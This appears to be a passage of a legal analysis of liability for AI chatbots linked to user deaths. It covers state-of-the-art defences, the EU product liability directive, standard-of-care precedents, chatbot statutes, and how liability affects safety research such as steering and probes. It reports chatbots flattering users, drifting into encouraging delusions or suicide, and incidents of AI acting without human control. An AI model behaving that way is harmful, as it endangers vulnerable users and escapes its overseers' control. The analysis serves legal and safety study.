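All of this assumes that the relevant date is close to the death. Boatland's bass boat had one obvious date, when it left the factory, because it didn't change after that. A chatbot has at least three possible dates: the product's release, its last update, and the fatal conversation.

Suppose a company launched a chatbot in May 2024, last updated its model in September 2025, and faces a suit over a death in November 2026.

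| Relevant date | Steering research that the jury could consider |
|---|---|
| Release, May 2024 | The papers of 2023 |
| Last update, September 2025 | Also persona vectors and the OpenAI study of GPT-4o |
| Fatal conversation, November 2026 | Also capping, the Gemini probes and the capping results on a reasoning model |

The company would argue that the state of the art should be judged as of the release date. Florida's statute uses the time of manufacture and expressly rules out the time of injury. American courts have also been reluctant to make manufacturers improve goods they have already sold. Under section 11 of the Restatement, a seller is generally liable for failing to recall a product only if the government ordered the recall, or if the seller began one and carried it out carelessly.

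But that reluctance comes largely from the difficulty and expense of finding and altering thousands of old machines. A chatbot runs on computers that the maker controls or rents, and the maker can replace every user's copy at once. In April 2025, OpenAI began withdrawing an overly flattering update to GPT-4o three days after releasing it. It would be strange to judge such a product as if it had left its maker's control when it was first released.

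Using the date of the last update as a compromise would reward neglect. A company that stopped improving its chatbot would be held to the standard of that date, while a rival that kept making improvements would face a higher standard after each one. Courts would also have to decide whether a change such as a new button in the app counts as an update to the model's character.

A better rule would judge the maker by what it could reasonably have tested and installed by the day of the conversation. This would give the company time to adopt a new technique, as *Boatland* requires, without fixing its duties at launch. No court seems to have adopted this rule for chatbots. In Florida, a judge would have to treat each version the company supplies as newly manufactured, which stretches the statute but does not contradict it. The Texas wording is more helpful, because the alternative design must have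 been feasible when the product left the maker's control, and a hosted chatbot arguably never does.

A negligence claim avoids most of the difficulty because it concerns how the company behaved. A company that keeps running a chatbot is still making decisions about it on the day of the conversation.

### Safety measures added later

A family will want jurors to hear that the company fixed the problem soon after the death. Verfassungsblog reports that Character Technologies added better detection, a notice after an hour of use and clearer reminders that the chatbot is not a real person. None of these depended on a scientific discovery, which suggests that the company could have added them earlier.

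Federal Rule of Evidence 407 bars a plaintiff from using a safety measure added after the injury to prove negligence, a defective design or the need for a warning. The rule is meant to avoid punishing companies for making their products safer. A plaintiff may still use the measure for other purposes, such as contradicting a witness or proving that a precaution was feasible if the defendant disputes that.

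That exception makes the state-of-the-art defence risky. If OpenAI tells a federal jury that it could not have made GPT-4o safer, it disputes feasibility, and the plaintiff can introduce the retrained model of October 2025 as evidence. OpenAI could instead argue that a safer design was possible but had too many drawbacks. In *Gauthier v. AMF* (1986), a case about a snow thrower, the federal appeals court for California and other western states held that a maker who argued only about such trade-offs had not disputed feasibility. This approach would keep the retrained model out of evidence, but OpenAI would give up the claim that nothing better was available.

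California's state courts are more generous to plaintiffs. In *Ault v. International Harvester* (1974), the plaintiff blamed an off-road vehicle's crash on its aluminium gearbox, and the company later switched to malleable iron. California's Supreme Court let the jury hear about the change because the state's rule excludes evidence of later measures only when it is used to prove negligence or culpable conduct, and strict liability requires neither. The court doubted that a mass producer would leave a dangerous product unimproved, and risk many more lawsuits, just to keep evidence out of one case.

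The two suits over Soelberg could therefore have different evidence about the same events. First County Bank could use the October 2025 retraining in state court to support a claim of defective design, but Soelberg's estate could not do so in federal court unless OpenAI disputed feasibility. The bank will lose this advantage if the state court decides that ChatGPT is a service, because *Ault* does not extend to negligence claims.

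Federal Rule 407 covers only measures taken after the injury, so the Habib family could point to anything OpenAI did before April 2026, including the retraining. Most courts also apply the rule only to the defendant's own measures. If a rival had started capping its chatbot a month after Mathias died, the rule would not stop the family from mentioning it, although the judge might find it irrelevant to what was feasible earlier.

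### The European Union's new directive

The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2024) settles several points still disputed in American courts. It makes manufacturers strictly liable for defective products and expressly includes software. It applies to products that reach the EU market or go into service after December 8, 2026 (December 9 in the original text, corrected in May 2026). Older products stay under the 1985 directive, which did not mention software.

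The directive defines "placing on the market" as first making a product available, and leaves courts to decide when a chatbot has changed enough to become a different product. ChatGPT has been on the European market for years, but a new model that OpenAI released in 2027 would probably count as a new product. A small update to an old model might not.

A product is defective if it lacks the safety that people are entitled to expect, and courts judge this as of the date when it left the manufacturer's control. A manufacturer keeps control for as long as it can supply updates, so for a hosted chatbot that date could be as late as the conversation. A company can usually escape liability by showing that a defect probably arose after the product went on sale. But it loses that defence if the defect comes from software under its control, or from the lack of an update "necessary to maintain safety".

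**Development risk.** To use the directive's version of the state-of-the-art defence, the manufacturer must prove that scientific and technical knowledge did not allow anyone to discover the defect, either at release or while it still controlled the product. In a 1997 case between the European Commission and the United Kingdom, the EU's Court of Justice held that similar words in the old directive referred to the most advanced knowledge, not the industry's practice, but that the knowledge must have been accessible. A secret like Horton's would therefore not count against a rival company.

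This defence is much narrower than the American ones. If a chatbot released in 2027 drifted into encouraging a user's delusions, its maker could not claim that persona drift was undiscoverable, because Lu and colleagues had published measurements of it. Showing that nobody yet knew how to prevent the drift would not establish the defence either, though the maker could still argue that people are not entitled to expect a safeguard that no one can build. A product is also not defective solely because a better one is already on the market or arrives later.

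Many European countries give plaintiffs little access to a defendant's files. Under the directive, a person with a plausible claim can ask the court to order disclosure of relevant evidence, with protection for trade secrets. If the company fails to comply, the court presumes that the product was defective. Reed Smith's *EU Product Liability Directive* (2026) adds that companies may have to compile evidence into an understandable form instead of handing over documents as they are.

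A family could therefore ask for a maker's own measurements of persona drift. A court is less certain to order access to the model for a replay, since disclosure has to be necessary and proportionate. If the company never measured anything, there may be little to disclose. But where technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult, a court must presume a defect, a causal link or both, once the claimant has shown that they are likely. The company can then try to rebut the presumption, for example by running a replay with and without capping.

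The directive covers "medically recognised damage to psychological health" as well as death and physical injury. A user who developed a diagnosed psychosis could claim even if they had not attempted suicide. Loneliness or attachment to a chatbot would probably not qualify without a recognised condition.

The old dispute over whether information is a product could return in Europe too. Verfassungsblog cites *KRONE-Verlag*, in which a reader was hurt after following inaccurate health advice in a newspaper. The Court of Justice held that the advice was not a product, although the printed newspaper was. A chatbot maker could likewise argue that its chatbot's replies are only information. That argument would be fairly weak against a claim about drift, which concerns how the software behaves over a whole conversation, but stronger against a claim about one piece of bad medical advice, which looks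 much more like the newspaper case.

### Progress in the member states

The directive requires governments to change their own laws by December 9, 2026. Reed Smith found in late summer 2026 that only Hungary, Croatia and Lithuania had finished. Twelve others had drafts, seven had taken first steps, and Greece, Luxembourg, Malta, Portugal and Spain had made no publicly known progress.

Germany has since adopted its new law, which parliament passed on October 8 and the official gazette published on October 27, according to Januschewsky (2026), in *Neue Produkthaftung*. As of December 4, Austria had only a ministry's draft and no government bill before parliament. In Sweden, a parliamentary committee backed a bill on November 19, but Sveriges riksdag's *Civilutskottet säger ja till en ny produktansvarslag* (2026) gives the bill's proposed starting date as January 1, 2027, more than three weeks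 after the deadline.

The development-risk defence will also differ between countries, because the directive lets them remove it under certain conditions. Finland plans to keep excluding it, Germany keeps it except for genetically engineered products, and Hungary restricts it for medicines. A chatbot maker that managed to prove a defect was undiscoverable could therefore avoid liability in Germany but not in Finland.

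Delay matters to families because a person generally cannot sue a private company directly under a directive that the national government has not implemented. Courts must interpret existing national law in line with the directive as far as the wording of that law allows, and someone who loses out because the government missed the deadline may have a claim against it. But if a chatbot released after the deadline and before Austria implemented the directive harmed a child, the family could have to argue over whether software is a product.

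## How a technique becomes the standard of care

A verdict against one chatbot maker doesn't require other makers to change anything. A precaution can become part of the standard of care for the whole industry in several ways. Most makers may adopt it until it becomes customary, or a court may decide that leaving it out is careless even if that is the custom. A legislature can require it, and a standards body can include it in a technical standard. Companies also accept precautions as part of a settlement, or because an insurer makes them a condition of coverage.

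These routes carry different weight in court. *Tort Law and Frontier AI Governance* (van der Merwe, Ramakrishnan and Anderljung, 2024) explains that courts often treat the breach of a safety statute as strong or even conclusive evidence of negligence, if legislators meant the statute to prevent the kind of harm that occurred. Ignoring the industry's safety standards and customs also counts heavily against a company. Complying with regulations helps a company less, because courts usually regard compliance as necessary but not sufficient to show reasonable care.

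### Tugboats without radios

The best-known case on careless industry custom began in March 1928, when the tugs *Montrose* and *Hooper* were towing coal barges from Norfolk, Virginia, to New York. At ten one night, a weather station at Arlington broadcast a forecast of fresh to strong winds, but neither tug received it. The only radios on board belonged to the tugs' masters and were not working. At about midnight, in fair weather, the tugs passed the Delaware Breakwater, where they could have sheltered. A gale rose the next day, and two of the barges later sank.

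In the Second Circuit's *The T.J. Hooper* (1932), Judge Learned Hand held that the tugs were unseaworthy because they had no working radio. A suitable set was cheap and reasonably reliable, and it gave warnings crews could get no other way. Hand also had unusually good evidence that hearing the forecast would have made a difference. Four other tows had taken shelter after a milder forecast that morning, and the *Montrose*'s master testified that he would have done the same if he had heard the evening one.

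Only one towing company supplied its tugs with radios. Hand answered that a whole trade may lag in adopting new devices, and that "Courts must in the end say what is required". Lawyers usually cite the case for that principle, but the ruling is narrower. Some tugs had radios and others did not, so Hand found no custom either way and was willing to say that the owners with radios were right and the rest "too slack".

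A plaintiff could use the narrower ruling to argue for probes. Google and Anthropic already run them in commercial products, so some makers evidently think them worth having. But those probes look for cyberattacks and weapons, and the defence could cite Hand's opinion in reply. Hand disregarded a federal statute requiring some radio equipment on ships because it covered transmitters for calling for help, which serve a very different purpose from receivers. A chatbot maker could likewise argue that a probe for detecting hackers serves a very different purpose from one for detecting users in distress. It could add that a program reading the text can also spot those users, whereas the tugs had no source of forecasts other than radio.

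Nobody has shown that any maker steers a regular commercial chatbot, so a plaintiff who argues that a maker should have used steering would have to rely on Hand's broader principle. Hand reserved it for precautions "so imperative that even their universal disregard will not excuse their omission". Steering is far from imperative yet, since prompting or retraining usually works just as well.

Courts have rarely gone so far with a particular technique. In *Helling v. Carey* (1974), Washington's Supreme Court held eye doctors negligent for failing to test a 32-year-old for glaucoma, although the profession did not routinely test anyone under 40. Courts and legislatures in several states opposed the decision. Judges normally let the medical profession's own custom set the standard, which helps explain how quickly one set of precautions in anaesthesia gained legal force.

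### Monitoring patients under anaesthesia

In the early 1980s, anaesthetists made up 3 percent of the faculty at Harvard's nine teaching hospitals but accounted for more than 12 percent of malpractice payouts, according to *ASA 1986 Monitoring Standards Launched New Era of Care, Improved Patient Safety* (Eichhorn, 2020). Harvard's own malpractice insurer asked whether the accidents were preventable. A committee that Eichhorn chaired reviewed past claims and concluded that closer monitoring would have prevented many of the accidents.

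The committee drew up its rules in 1985 and published them in a medical journal in August 1986. Eichhorn, Cooper and colleagues (1987), in *From the Literature*, list the main requirements:

- An anaesthetist stays with the patient throughout.
- The anaesthetist measures blood pressure and heart rate at least every five minutes and keeps a continuous display of the heart's electrical activity.
- The anaesthetist monitors breathing and circulation continuously, each by at least one method from a list.
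- Every anaesthesia machine has an oxygen analyser, and an alarm sounds if a ventilator comes loose.
- A means of taking the patient's temperature is ready to hand.

The American Society of Anesthesiologists adopted similar national standards that October. Most American anaesthetists already followed several of these practices in their own way. For each thing to be monitored, such as blood oxygen, the standards gave an objective and the methods for meeting it. The society was cautious about new technology. Pulse oximeters, which estimate blood oxygen by passing light through the skin, were just coming into wider use, so the society only "encouraged" them in 1986 and did not require them until 1989.

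Both committees deliberately called their rules "standards of care" instead of "guidelines". As Eichhorn puts it, a doctor who wilfully departed from them and injured a patient was bound to lose in court.

The evidence at the time was thin. Islam and Auerbach call it "speculative" in *The Impact Of Intraoperative Monitoring On Patient Safety*. A later study of about a million operations at the Harvard hospitals between 1976 and 1988 found eleven major accidents due solely to anaesthesia, only one of them in the three and a half years after the new rules. This could be due to chance. If eleven accidents fell at random over those thirteen years, one or none would fall in the last three and a half about one time in six.

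In 1993, four years after oximeters became compulsory, a randomised trial of 20,802 patients found that oximeters detected more episodes of low oxygen but did not measurably reduce deaths or complications. Cochrane's *Does monitoring oxygen level with a pulse oximeter during and after surgery*, a 2014 review of five studies with 22,992 patients, also found no evidence that oximeters improved outcomes. By then no hospital could ethically withhold basic monitoring, so a trial without any was no longer possible.

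Insurers acted before the profession did. In 1975 The Doctors' Company, a California insurer owned by its members, began requiring its anaesthetists to use two methods of monitoring at once and never to leave the room without a competent replacement, as its president, Sabella, recalls in *CA Insurer Notes Fewer Claims, Lower Premiums* (1987). Once national standards existed, other insurers offered discounts for following them. *Anesthesiologists' Claims, Insurance Premiums Reduced* (Turpin, 1990) surveys these schemes state by state. In 1987 Massachusetts approved discounts of 15 to 20 percent for anaesthetists who followed the standards and used oximeters and, where appropriate, capnographs, which measure exhaled carbon dioxide. Insurers in Alabama, Indiana and Kansas gave discounts of 20 to 25 percent. By 1990 an insurer in Louisiana required oximeters.

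Claims for injuries from lack of oxygen then fell. The Massachusetts insurer had been receiving six to eight a year, but it received none between January 1988 and March 1989 and two in the next eleven months. *Risk Manager Notes Improvement in Anesthesia Losses* (Holzer, 1989) reports that Harvard's anaesthetists paid 33 percent less for insurance in 1989 than in 1988.

The lower premiums are weaker evidence than Eichhorn suggests. Eichhorn treats them as a form of proof because actuaries don't lower premiums out of charity, but insurers offered some of the discounts in advance as inducements. Islam and Auerbach also point out that other researchers give as much credit to better training and safer drugs.

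### How far the precedent applies to chatbots

Anaesthetists had to use oximeters before anyone had tested them in a large trial, and the trial then found no benefit. A chatbot maker therefore can't assume that courts will wait for proof that steering or monitoring saves lives. In both fields, the injuries are rare but terrible, and lawsuits and publicity created pressure to act. Eichhorn also stresses that the standards were meant to change behaviour and that the machines were a way to do it. For a chatbot company, the equivalent behaviour would be to monitor long emotional conversations and respond when one goes wrong, and a probe is only one way to do that.

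The comparison with oximeters is weaker for steering than for monitoring. An oximeter only takes a measurement, and a hospital could buy one ready-made. Steering changes the chatbot's replies, and engineers have to build and test a new steering vector for each model.

Responding to alarms is also harder for a chatbot maker than for an anaesthetist. An anaesthetist watches one patient and can act within seconds, while a maker with hundreds of millions of users might face hundreds of thousands of false alarms a week. Even hospitals struggle with frequent alarms. Islam and Auerbach cite an intensive care study in which an alarm sounded every 37 minutes and 72 percent of alarms led to no change in treatment.

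AI companies cannot set their own legal standard as doctors did. A court would judge whether their custom was reasonable, as Hand did with the tug owners' custom. The companies also have a reason to avoid writing detailed standards. Eichhorn thinks the anaesthetists' society is highly unlikely to issue any more, partly because of the legal consequences, and an AI company's lawyers could easily have the same concern.

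Insurers have less claims data on chatbots than they had on anaesthesia. Holzer notes that Harvard's anaesthesia standards drew partly on 13 years of claims, whereas the chatbot suits go back only to 2024. No insurer appears to require probes or steering. An insurer could offer a discount to makers whose monitoring passed a set test, but this would put less pressure on the largest makers. The advocacy group Public Knowledge, in *Kids & Teens Safety Regulations for AI Chatbots Could Backfire*, describes an occasional wrongful death suit as a mere nuisance to a company worth $500 billion, as OpenAI then was. Insurers would have more influence over small app companies, but many of those rent their models and cannot access the activations that probes and steering require.

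### Settlements and technical standards

Most viable injury claims settle before judgment, so settlements may change practice sooner than verdicts do. A private settlement binds only the parties, so the end of Garcia's case set no standard for anyone else. A settlement with a state can go further, because the state can ask for changes that protect all its residents. The eight states that sued OpenAI in October 2026 could demand regular tests for flattery and persona drift. Rivals could ignore such an agreement, and courts limit the use of settlements as evidence. But if OpenAI published a test and ran it every month, other companies would find it hard to call testing impractical.

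Companies also change their products while a suit is pending. Public Knowledge reports that after Garcia sued, Character.AI gave users under 18 a separate, more restrictive model, and in November 2025 stopped letting them have open-ended conversations. If other companion apps did the same, the restriction could become customary without any court requiring it.

The best-known technical standard for AI in the United States is the AI Risk Management Framework, a voluntary guide from the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). In *Catastrophic Liability*, Kierans, Rittichier and colleagues (2025) cite the tugboat case to argue that voluntary standards like this one already carry legal force, because courts judge negligence by what is reasonable, not just by what is common.

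Their argument works better for specific standards than for the NIST framework, which sets out a process for identifying, measuring and managing risks but names no technique for keeping a chatbot's character stable. A plaintiff could use the framework to ask why a company had never measured drift, but could hardly use it to show that the company should have capped its model's activations. Aviation has a more demanding software standard, DO-178C, which requires developers to document their work throughout a program's life so that regulators can audit it. Nobody appears to have written an equivalent for a chatbot's character.

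### The chatbot statutes

No US chatbot law appears to require steering, capping or probes. The table gives the position in early December 2026.

| Measure | Status | What it does | Technique or result? |
|---|---|---|---|
| California, SB 243 | In force | Requires a protocol on suicide and self-harm, crisis referrals, and reminders for minors | Mostly process; names a few external measures |
| California, AB 316 | In force | Removes the defence that the AI acted on its own | Neither |
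| California, child-safety law of September 2026 | Signed | Requires a risk assessment, evidence of mitigation and an independent audit | Process, with outside checking |
| New York, S9051B | Signed; takes effect January 1, 2027 | Bans twelve kinds of "unsafe" feature for minors | Result |
| Federal AI LEAD Act | Proposed; no sign that Congress has passed it | Creates a federal product liability claim for harm from AI | Neither; turns on alternative designs |
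| NIST framework | Voluntary | Describes how to manage AI risks | Process |

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 243* (2025) applies to companion chatbots, which it defines as AI systems that give human-like responses and can meet a user's social needs. Operators may not let these chatbots talk to users without maintaining a protocol for preventing content about suicide and self-harm, which must include referring users who express suicidal thoughts to a crisis service. At least every three hours, operators must also remind users they know to be minors that the chatbot is not human and that they should take a break. Anyone injured by a violation can sue for actual damages or $1,000 per violation, whichever is greater.

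SB 243 comes closest to addressing internal methods when it requires operators to use "evidence-based methods for measuring suicidal ideation", a phrase it does not define. A probe might qualify if the operator had tested it properly, and so might a program that reads the text. But probes have trouble with metaphors, so a probe would be hard to defend on its own. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Understanding the New Wave of Chatbot Legislation* points out that monitoring users in this way could also conflict with operators' existing privacy obligations.

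From July 2027, SB 243 requires operators to report each year how many crisis referrals they made, and the state will publish data from the reports. Lawyers could then compare one company with another, which would help establish what is customary. But a count of referrals doesn't show how many people in danger the software missed. Complying with SB 243 also gives an operator no immunity, since the act preserves the operator's duties under other laws.

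California's AB 316 prevents AI developers and users from escaping liability in civil suits by arguing that the AI acted autonomously. O'Melveny's *California Continues its Push to Regulate AI* (2025) calls this the "removal of a certain defense." If a chatbot's character drifted and it encouraged a suicide, the maker could not blame the model, but could still argue that nobody had a workable way to prevent the drift. The dispute would then be about what the maker could have done.

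New York has gone further towards regulating results. Its first companion chatbot law has been in effect since November 5, 2025, according to AlgeriaTech, a technology news site. In October 2026 it added S9051B, which defines AI companions to include most chatbots that hold a continuing conversation, as Bot Mutiny's *New York Bans Unsafe AI Chatbot Features for Minors* (2026) explains. A chatbot is exempt only if its provider offers it solely for a narrow purpose, such as customer service. The attorney general can seek up to $25,000 per violation. According to the law firm Fox Rothschild, the outputs that the law bans for users under 18 include suggesting that the chatbot is human, implying a personal relationship with the user, and "flattery or sycophancy".

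This is the first of these laws to address sycophancy, the trait at the centre of the GPT-4o suits, and it lets the company choose the method. The company could try retraining, a stricter prompt or a cap on a sycophancy vector. As far as published accounts show, only the attorney general can enforce the law, but a family whose child died after months of flattery could cite a violation as evidence of negligence.

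In October 2025, California's governor, Gavin Newsom, vetoed AB 1064, a stricter result rule. It would have barred companies from offering children a companion chatbot that was foreseeably capable of encouraging self-harm or violence, among other things (California Legislature, *Governor's Veto*, 2025). Newsom thought such a broad rule might amount to banning children from using chatbots (DLA Piper, 2025). In September 2026, he signed a law that requires developers to assess the risks to children, show how they tried to remove those risks and submit to an independent audit (Levy, *New York enacts ban on 'unsafe' chatbot behavior with kids*, 2026).

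### Developers, renters and companies that run open models

A rule that names an internal method can bind only a company that is able to use it.

| Company | Access to activations | What it can do |
|---|---|---|
| Trains a model and runs it | Full | Retrain, steer, cap, monitor, prompt and filter |
| Rents a model through an interface | Usually none | Prompt, insert reminders, filter text, limit the app |
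| Runs a downloaded open model | Full | Steer, cap, monitor, prompt and filter; often retrain |
| Trains a model and releases it for download | Full before release, none on other companies' computers | Change the weights before release |

SB 243 applies to the operator, meaning whoever makes the chatbot platform available to a user in California. That includes an app company that rents its model and has no access to the model's activations. Such a company can meet the statute's requirements with prompts, filters and notices. If California amended the act to require activation capping, the company would have to persuade its supplier to provide it or find another model.

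Developers could remove this obstacle by offering capping as a setting, or by sending customers a drift score with each reply. An app company that then left the setting off would be in much the same position as a tug owner who chose not to buy a cheap radio. Until developers offer one of these tools, a negligence claim over steering makes far more sense against the developer than against the app company.

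Companies that run open models are the most exposed to liability. They control the activations, and a family suing the maker of a companion app built on Llama 3.3 70B could rely directly on the capping experiments by Lu and colleagues, without arguing that the results carry over to a closed model. Such an app may be built by a handful of engineers who have never read the research. The law still requires them to take reasonable care, though a jury might expect less original research from them than from OpenAI.

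Senators Dick Durbin and Josh Hawley introduced the AI LEAD Act in 2025. As Public Knowledge reads the bill, a developer whose system caused harm would have to prove that it had adopted a reasonable alternative design or that none existed. That would give families nationwide an advantage similar to the one California's risk-benefit test provides.

Under the bill, a company that deploys someone else's model would be liable only if it intentionally misused the model or substantially modified it in a way the developer had not authorised or anticipated. A company that ran an open model unchanged would therefore be fairly safe from liability, while one that added an internal cap to protect its users might have made a substantial modification. Public Knowledge also worries that small teams releasing open models could be liable for uses they cannot control. An exemption for good-faith safety changes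 would help the company that added the cap but not these teams.

### Naming a technique or requiring a result

A rule that specifically required steering would be easy to enforce. An inspector could check whether the software contained a cap, and a family could prove a violation without a long dispute between experts. But a maker could comply without making anyone safer, by setting the threshold so low that the cap never took effect. Legislators could hardly set the threshold themselves, because the right value differs from model to model.

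Such a rule would also soon be outdated. If a legislature had required the leading steering method at the end of 2023, makers would have had to add simple vectors. Just over a year later, AxBench found that vectors of this kind were far less effective than a prompt.

Requiring a result lets makers replace a poor technique with a better one, and lets companies that rent their models comply. The difficulty lies in saying what result is good enough. The New York law bans flattery of minors and, in published summaries, gives no permitted rate. Suppose a chatbot flatters the user in only one reply in 1,000, and a 15-year-old receives 50 replies a day for a month. The chance of at least one flattering reply is

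1 − 0.999^1500 = 78 percent

Read literally, the law would put nearly any chatbot maker in violation, however good its model. The Business Council, a New York business group, predicted in its memo against an earlier version, *S.9051 (Gonzalez) / A.10379A (Bores)*, that the bill would effectively ban minors from useful tools. The final act has a section on rulemaking, according to the New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law*, so regulations may make the standard more practical.

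A workable rule would state a maximum rate of harmful conversations and a way of measuring it. If the limit were one in 1,000 among users in distress, an auditor would need about 3,000 test conversations without a failure to be 95 percent confident that the chatbot met it. (With no failures in n independent tests, the true rate is probably below 3/n.) Simulated users would make that many tests affordable. If 0.15 percent of ChatGPT's 900 million weekly users show signs of suicidal planning, and each has one such conversation a week, a failure rate of one in 1,000 would still mean 1,350 harmful conversations every week.

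Makers could also train their models to pass the test, so an outside auditor should write the test conversations and keep them secret. Many of the conversations should be long, because short prompts don't reveal drift. Clinicians would have to agree on the grading criteria in advance. The California legislature considered regular third-party audits for SB 243, according to the State Assembly's analysis of an earlier draft, but the final act does not require them.

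On present evidence, a rule about results is the better choice. Steering has worked too poorly against flattery, and been tested too little on people in distress, for a legislature to require it of every developer. A technique could still be added to such a rule later, much as the oximeter was added to the anaesthetists' standards. The society set an objective, encouraged oximeters while they were new, and required them once hospitals could readily get them. A chatbot standard could likewise set a maximum failure rate and encourage developers to monitor activations, then require a particular method only if it kept outperforming prompts and retraining in independent tests. In the meantime, the standard could require developers to measure drift by any method they chose, keep the records, and share the results with the companies that rent their models.

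## What liability does to safety research

A company that measures its chatbot's drift every month learns how to make the product safer, but it also creates records that a plaintiff's lawyer can demand. The threat of lawsuits might lead the company to study its models more closely to prevent injuries, or to study them less to leave fewer records. Legal scholars have predicted both. The little evidence available comes mostly from social media companies.

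### Whether liability pays for better designs

The basic case for liability has two premises and a conclusion:

1. A company that has to pay for injuries saves money by preventing them.
2. It understands its own models better than any court or regulator does.
3. It will therefore look for safer designs and adopt any that cost less than the injuries they prevent.

The Future of Life Institute (2026), a nonprofit, uses this reasoning in a model bill that would make developers of the most advanced AI strictly liable. The institute predicts that developers would then work harder to make their models safe before release.

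The first premise holds only if the company would have to pay, and under negligence law it pays only if it was careless. The law professor Gabriel Weil thinks this gives companies little reason to invent new safety practices. He observes in *The Case for AI Liability* (2025) that when an SUV hits a pedestrian, courts ask whether the driver was drunk, texting or speeding, but not whether the trip was worth the risk or whether a smaller car would have done. He expects courts to be equally narrow with AI developers, asking only whether the developers used well-established safety practices.

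Suppose a chatbot causes ten serious injuries a year, each costing the victim $10 million, and its maker already follows every established practice. The maker's researchers could develop a steering method for $15 million that would prevent four of the injuries.

| Invented figures, in millions of dollars | Cost under negligence, if Weil is right | Cost under strict liability |
|---|---|---|
| Does no research | 0 | 100 |
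| Develops the method and uses it | 15 | 75 |
| Develops the method but leaves it out | 15 to 55 | 115 |

Under negligence, the research costs the company $15 million and saves it nothing. It also creates a risk that a jury will learn of the method and make the company pay for the four injuries the method would have prevented. Under strict liability, the same research leaves the company $25 million better off.

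Weil would therefore have courts treat developing the most advanced AI like blasting with dynamite or keeping a tiger, where people must pay for the harm they cause even if they were careful. Whether this fits existing law is disputed. An "abnormally dangerous" activity must be uncommon, and hundreds of millions of people use chatbots. Weil answers that *training* the most advanced models is still uncommon because it takes so much computing power. He accepts that courts would also have to find a highly significant risk that remains even when developers take reasonable care, and that this finding is likely to be contested.

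Weil's argument is designed for disasters that hurt outsiders, so it fits the chatbot suits imperfectly. He notes that a product's users can partly protect themselves by switching to a competitor. Switching offers little protection against flattery, because people tend to enjoy it. A 2025 Rhode Island bill that Weil helped to design covers only people who were not using the AI, according to AI Frontiers' *We're Not Ready for AI Liability* (2025). A law like that might help the estate of Suzanne Adams, whose son was using ChatGPT, but not the Raines.

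Weil concedes in *Your AI Breaks It?* that strict liability also leaves a shortfall in safety research, which is a public good because others can benefit from it without paying. If the company in the example published its method, an identical rival could copy it and pay $60 million a year, while the inventor paid $75 million. Each company would prefer the other to do the research. Weil suggests making up the shortfall with prizes for breakthroughs, government subsidies and private philanthropy.

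He probably overstates how little negligence law demands. The companies in the table saw and tugboat cases lost even though they had done no less than most of their competitors. But the saw brake and the radio already existed. Negligence law can push companies to adopt an invention that works, but it gives them much less reason to look for a new one. Activation steering is somewhere between a working invention and one still to be found, since the basic method is public but someone still has to make it work on each commercial model and test it on conversations with people in distress.

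### Ramakrishnan's defence of negligence

In *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence*, Yale law professor Ketan Ramakrishnan argues that a developer can be liable in negligence even when no known precaution would have worked, because a jury can judge the decision to release the product. The paper cites *Lance v. Wyeth*, a 2014 Pennsylvania case in which the court held that a drug company breaches its duty by selling a drug it knows, or should know, is too harmful for anyone to use. A jury could likewise find a company careless for releasing a chatbot that it could not stop from encouraging suicide.

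Ramakrishnan found no AI developer that had answered such a suit by claiming that nobody could have predicted or prevented the model's behaviour. In its answer to the Raines' suit, OpenAI says that it tested GPT-4o thoroughly and built in safeguards. If Ramakrishnan is right, the company in the example could not assume it would pay nothing for its ten injuries, and research that prevented four of them might be worth the money even under negligence.

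He has three main reasons for preferring negligence to general strict liability:

- **Benefits to other people.** A developer earns nothing from many of the benefits its model brings to society. If it had to pay for all the harm, it might withhold features that do more good than harm. A jury in a negligence case can take those benefits into account.
- **Bankruptcy.** Once a disaster is large enough to ruin a company, strict liability gives the company no reason to prevent an even larger one. Under negligence, extra care might still persuade a jury to clear it. This matters more for a mass catastrophe than for a single suicide, though a few verdicts could ruin a small companion app.
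- **Information.** A plaintiff who has to prove carelessness has to dig into the company's safety tests and internal arguments, and the findings often become public.

He would also make negligence easier to prove. If a chatbot encouraged a user to kill himself, or confirmed a psychotic user's plainly false beliefs, he would let the jury infer carelessness from that behaviour alone. A stronger version would require the company to prove that it had been careful. Either version would make internal research more valuable to the defence, because the company could show the jury records of having measured drift, tried capping and chosen something better. Without such research, it would have little evidence of care.

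Ramakrishnan qualifies his defence of negligence mainly because, he argues, any form of liability discourages developers from investigating their products' risks and disclosing what they find. He finds this especially disturbing in AI, where so much of the expertise is inside the companies. Strict liability would not solve the problem, because if a company is proved to have known of a danger, a court can still add punitive damages to punish it. He concludes that the government, or independent experts with legal powers, must check developers' work before anyone is hurt.

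### Research as evidence against its author

Suppose a company publishes a paper showing that its chatbot flatters people more as conversations get longer, and that a steering vector halves the problem. The company decides not to use the vector. Six months later, a man dies after weeks of conversation in which the chatbot agreed with everything he said. The paper helps his family prove that the company knew of the danger and that a remedy existed, which are two of the hardest points in a steering claim.

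The same paper would be weaker evidence against a rival. It might show that a remedy was possible, but not that the rival's chatbot had the same fault or that the rival knew about it. The company that does and publishes the research therefore takes on most of the legal risk.

Keeping a safety experiment's result secret might not help a company, because a family suing it could demand its internal records and then accuse it of hiding the danger. The company's records are least likely to be used against it if it never runs the experiment. But ignorance is a weak defence in California, where a company would struggle to justify a design it never tested.

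In their Axios column *Behind the Curtain*, VandeHei and Allen (2026) call candour "good for safety but terrible for litigation". They expect companies' lawyers to press for less of it, but note the opposing view that a company could cite its warnings to show that it took the risks seriously. That defence should work best for a company that acted on its findings. A paper on drift is evidence of care when the company follows it with a tested remedy, but a company that publishes one and then does nothing looks indifferent.

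Plaintiffs already use companies' own warnings and records against them. The eight states that sued OpenAI in October 2026 cite whistleblowers and other internal critics to argue that the company should have known its products were dangerous, as Bernard and Hendrix explain. The states also quote OpenAI's admissions about an incident involving its AI agents and Hugging Face, a site where developers share models. They also accuse OpenAI of breaking a pledge to devote more of its computing power to safety research. That last accusation gives companies that have publicly promised to do safety research a reason to do it.

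In November 2026, four advocacy groups sued Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX. The Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026) begins with reports that several of the companies were investigating thousands of incidents in which their AI had acted without human control. A company's effort to find out what went wrong can thus become part of the case against it. In the Raines' suit, some of the family's best evidence also comes from OpenAI's own moderation software, and a company without such software would not have created that evidence.

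### What happened in other industries

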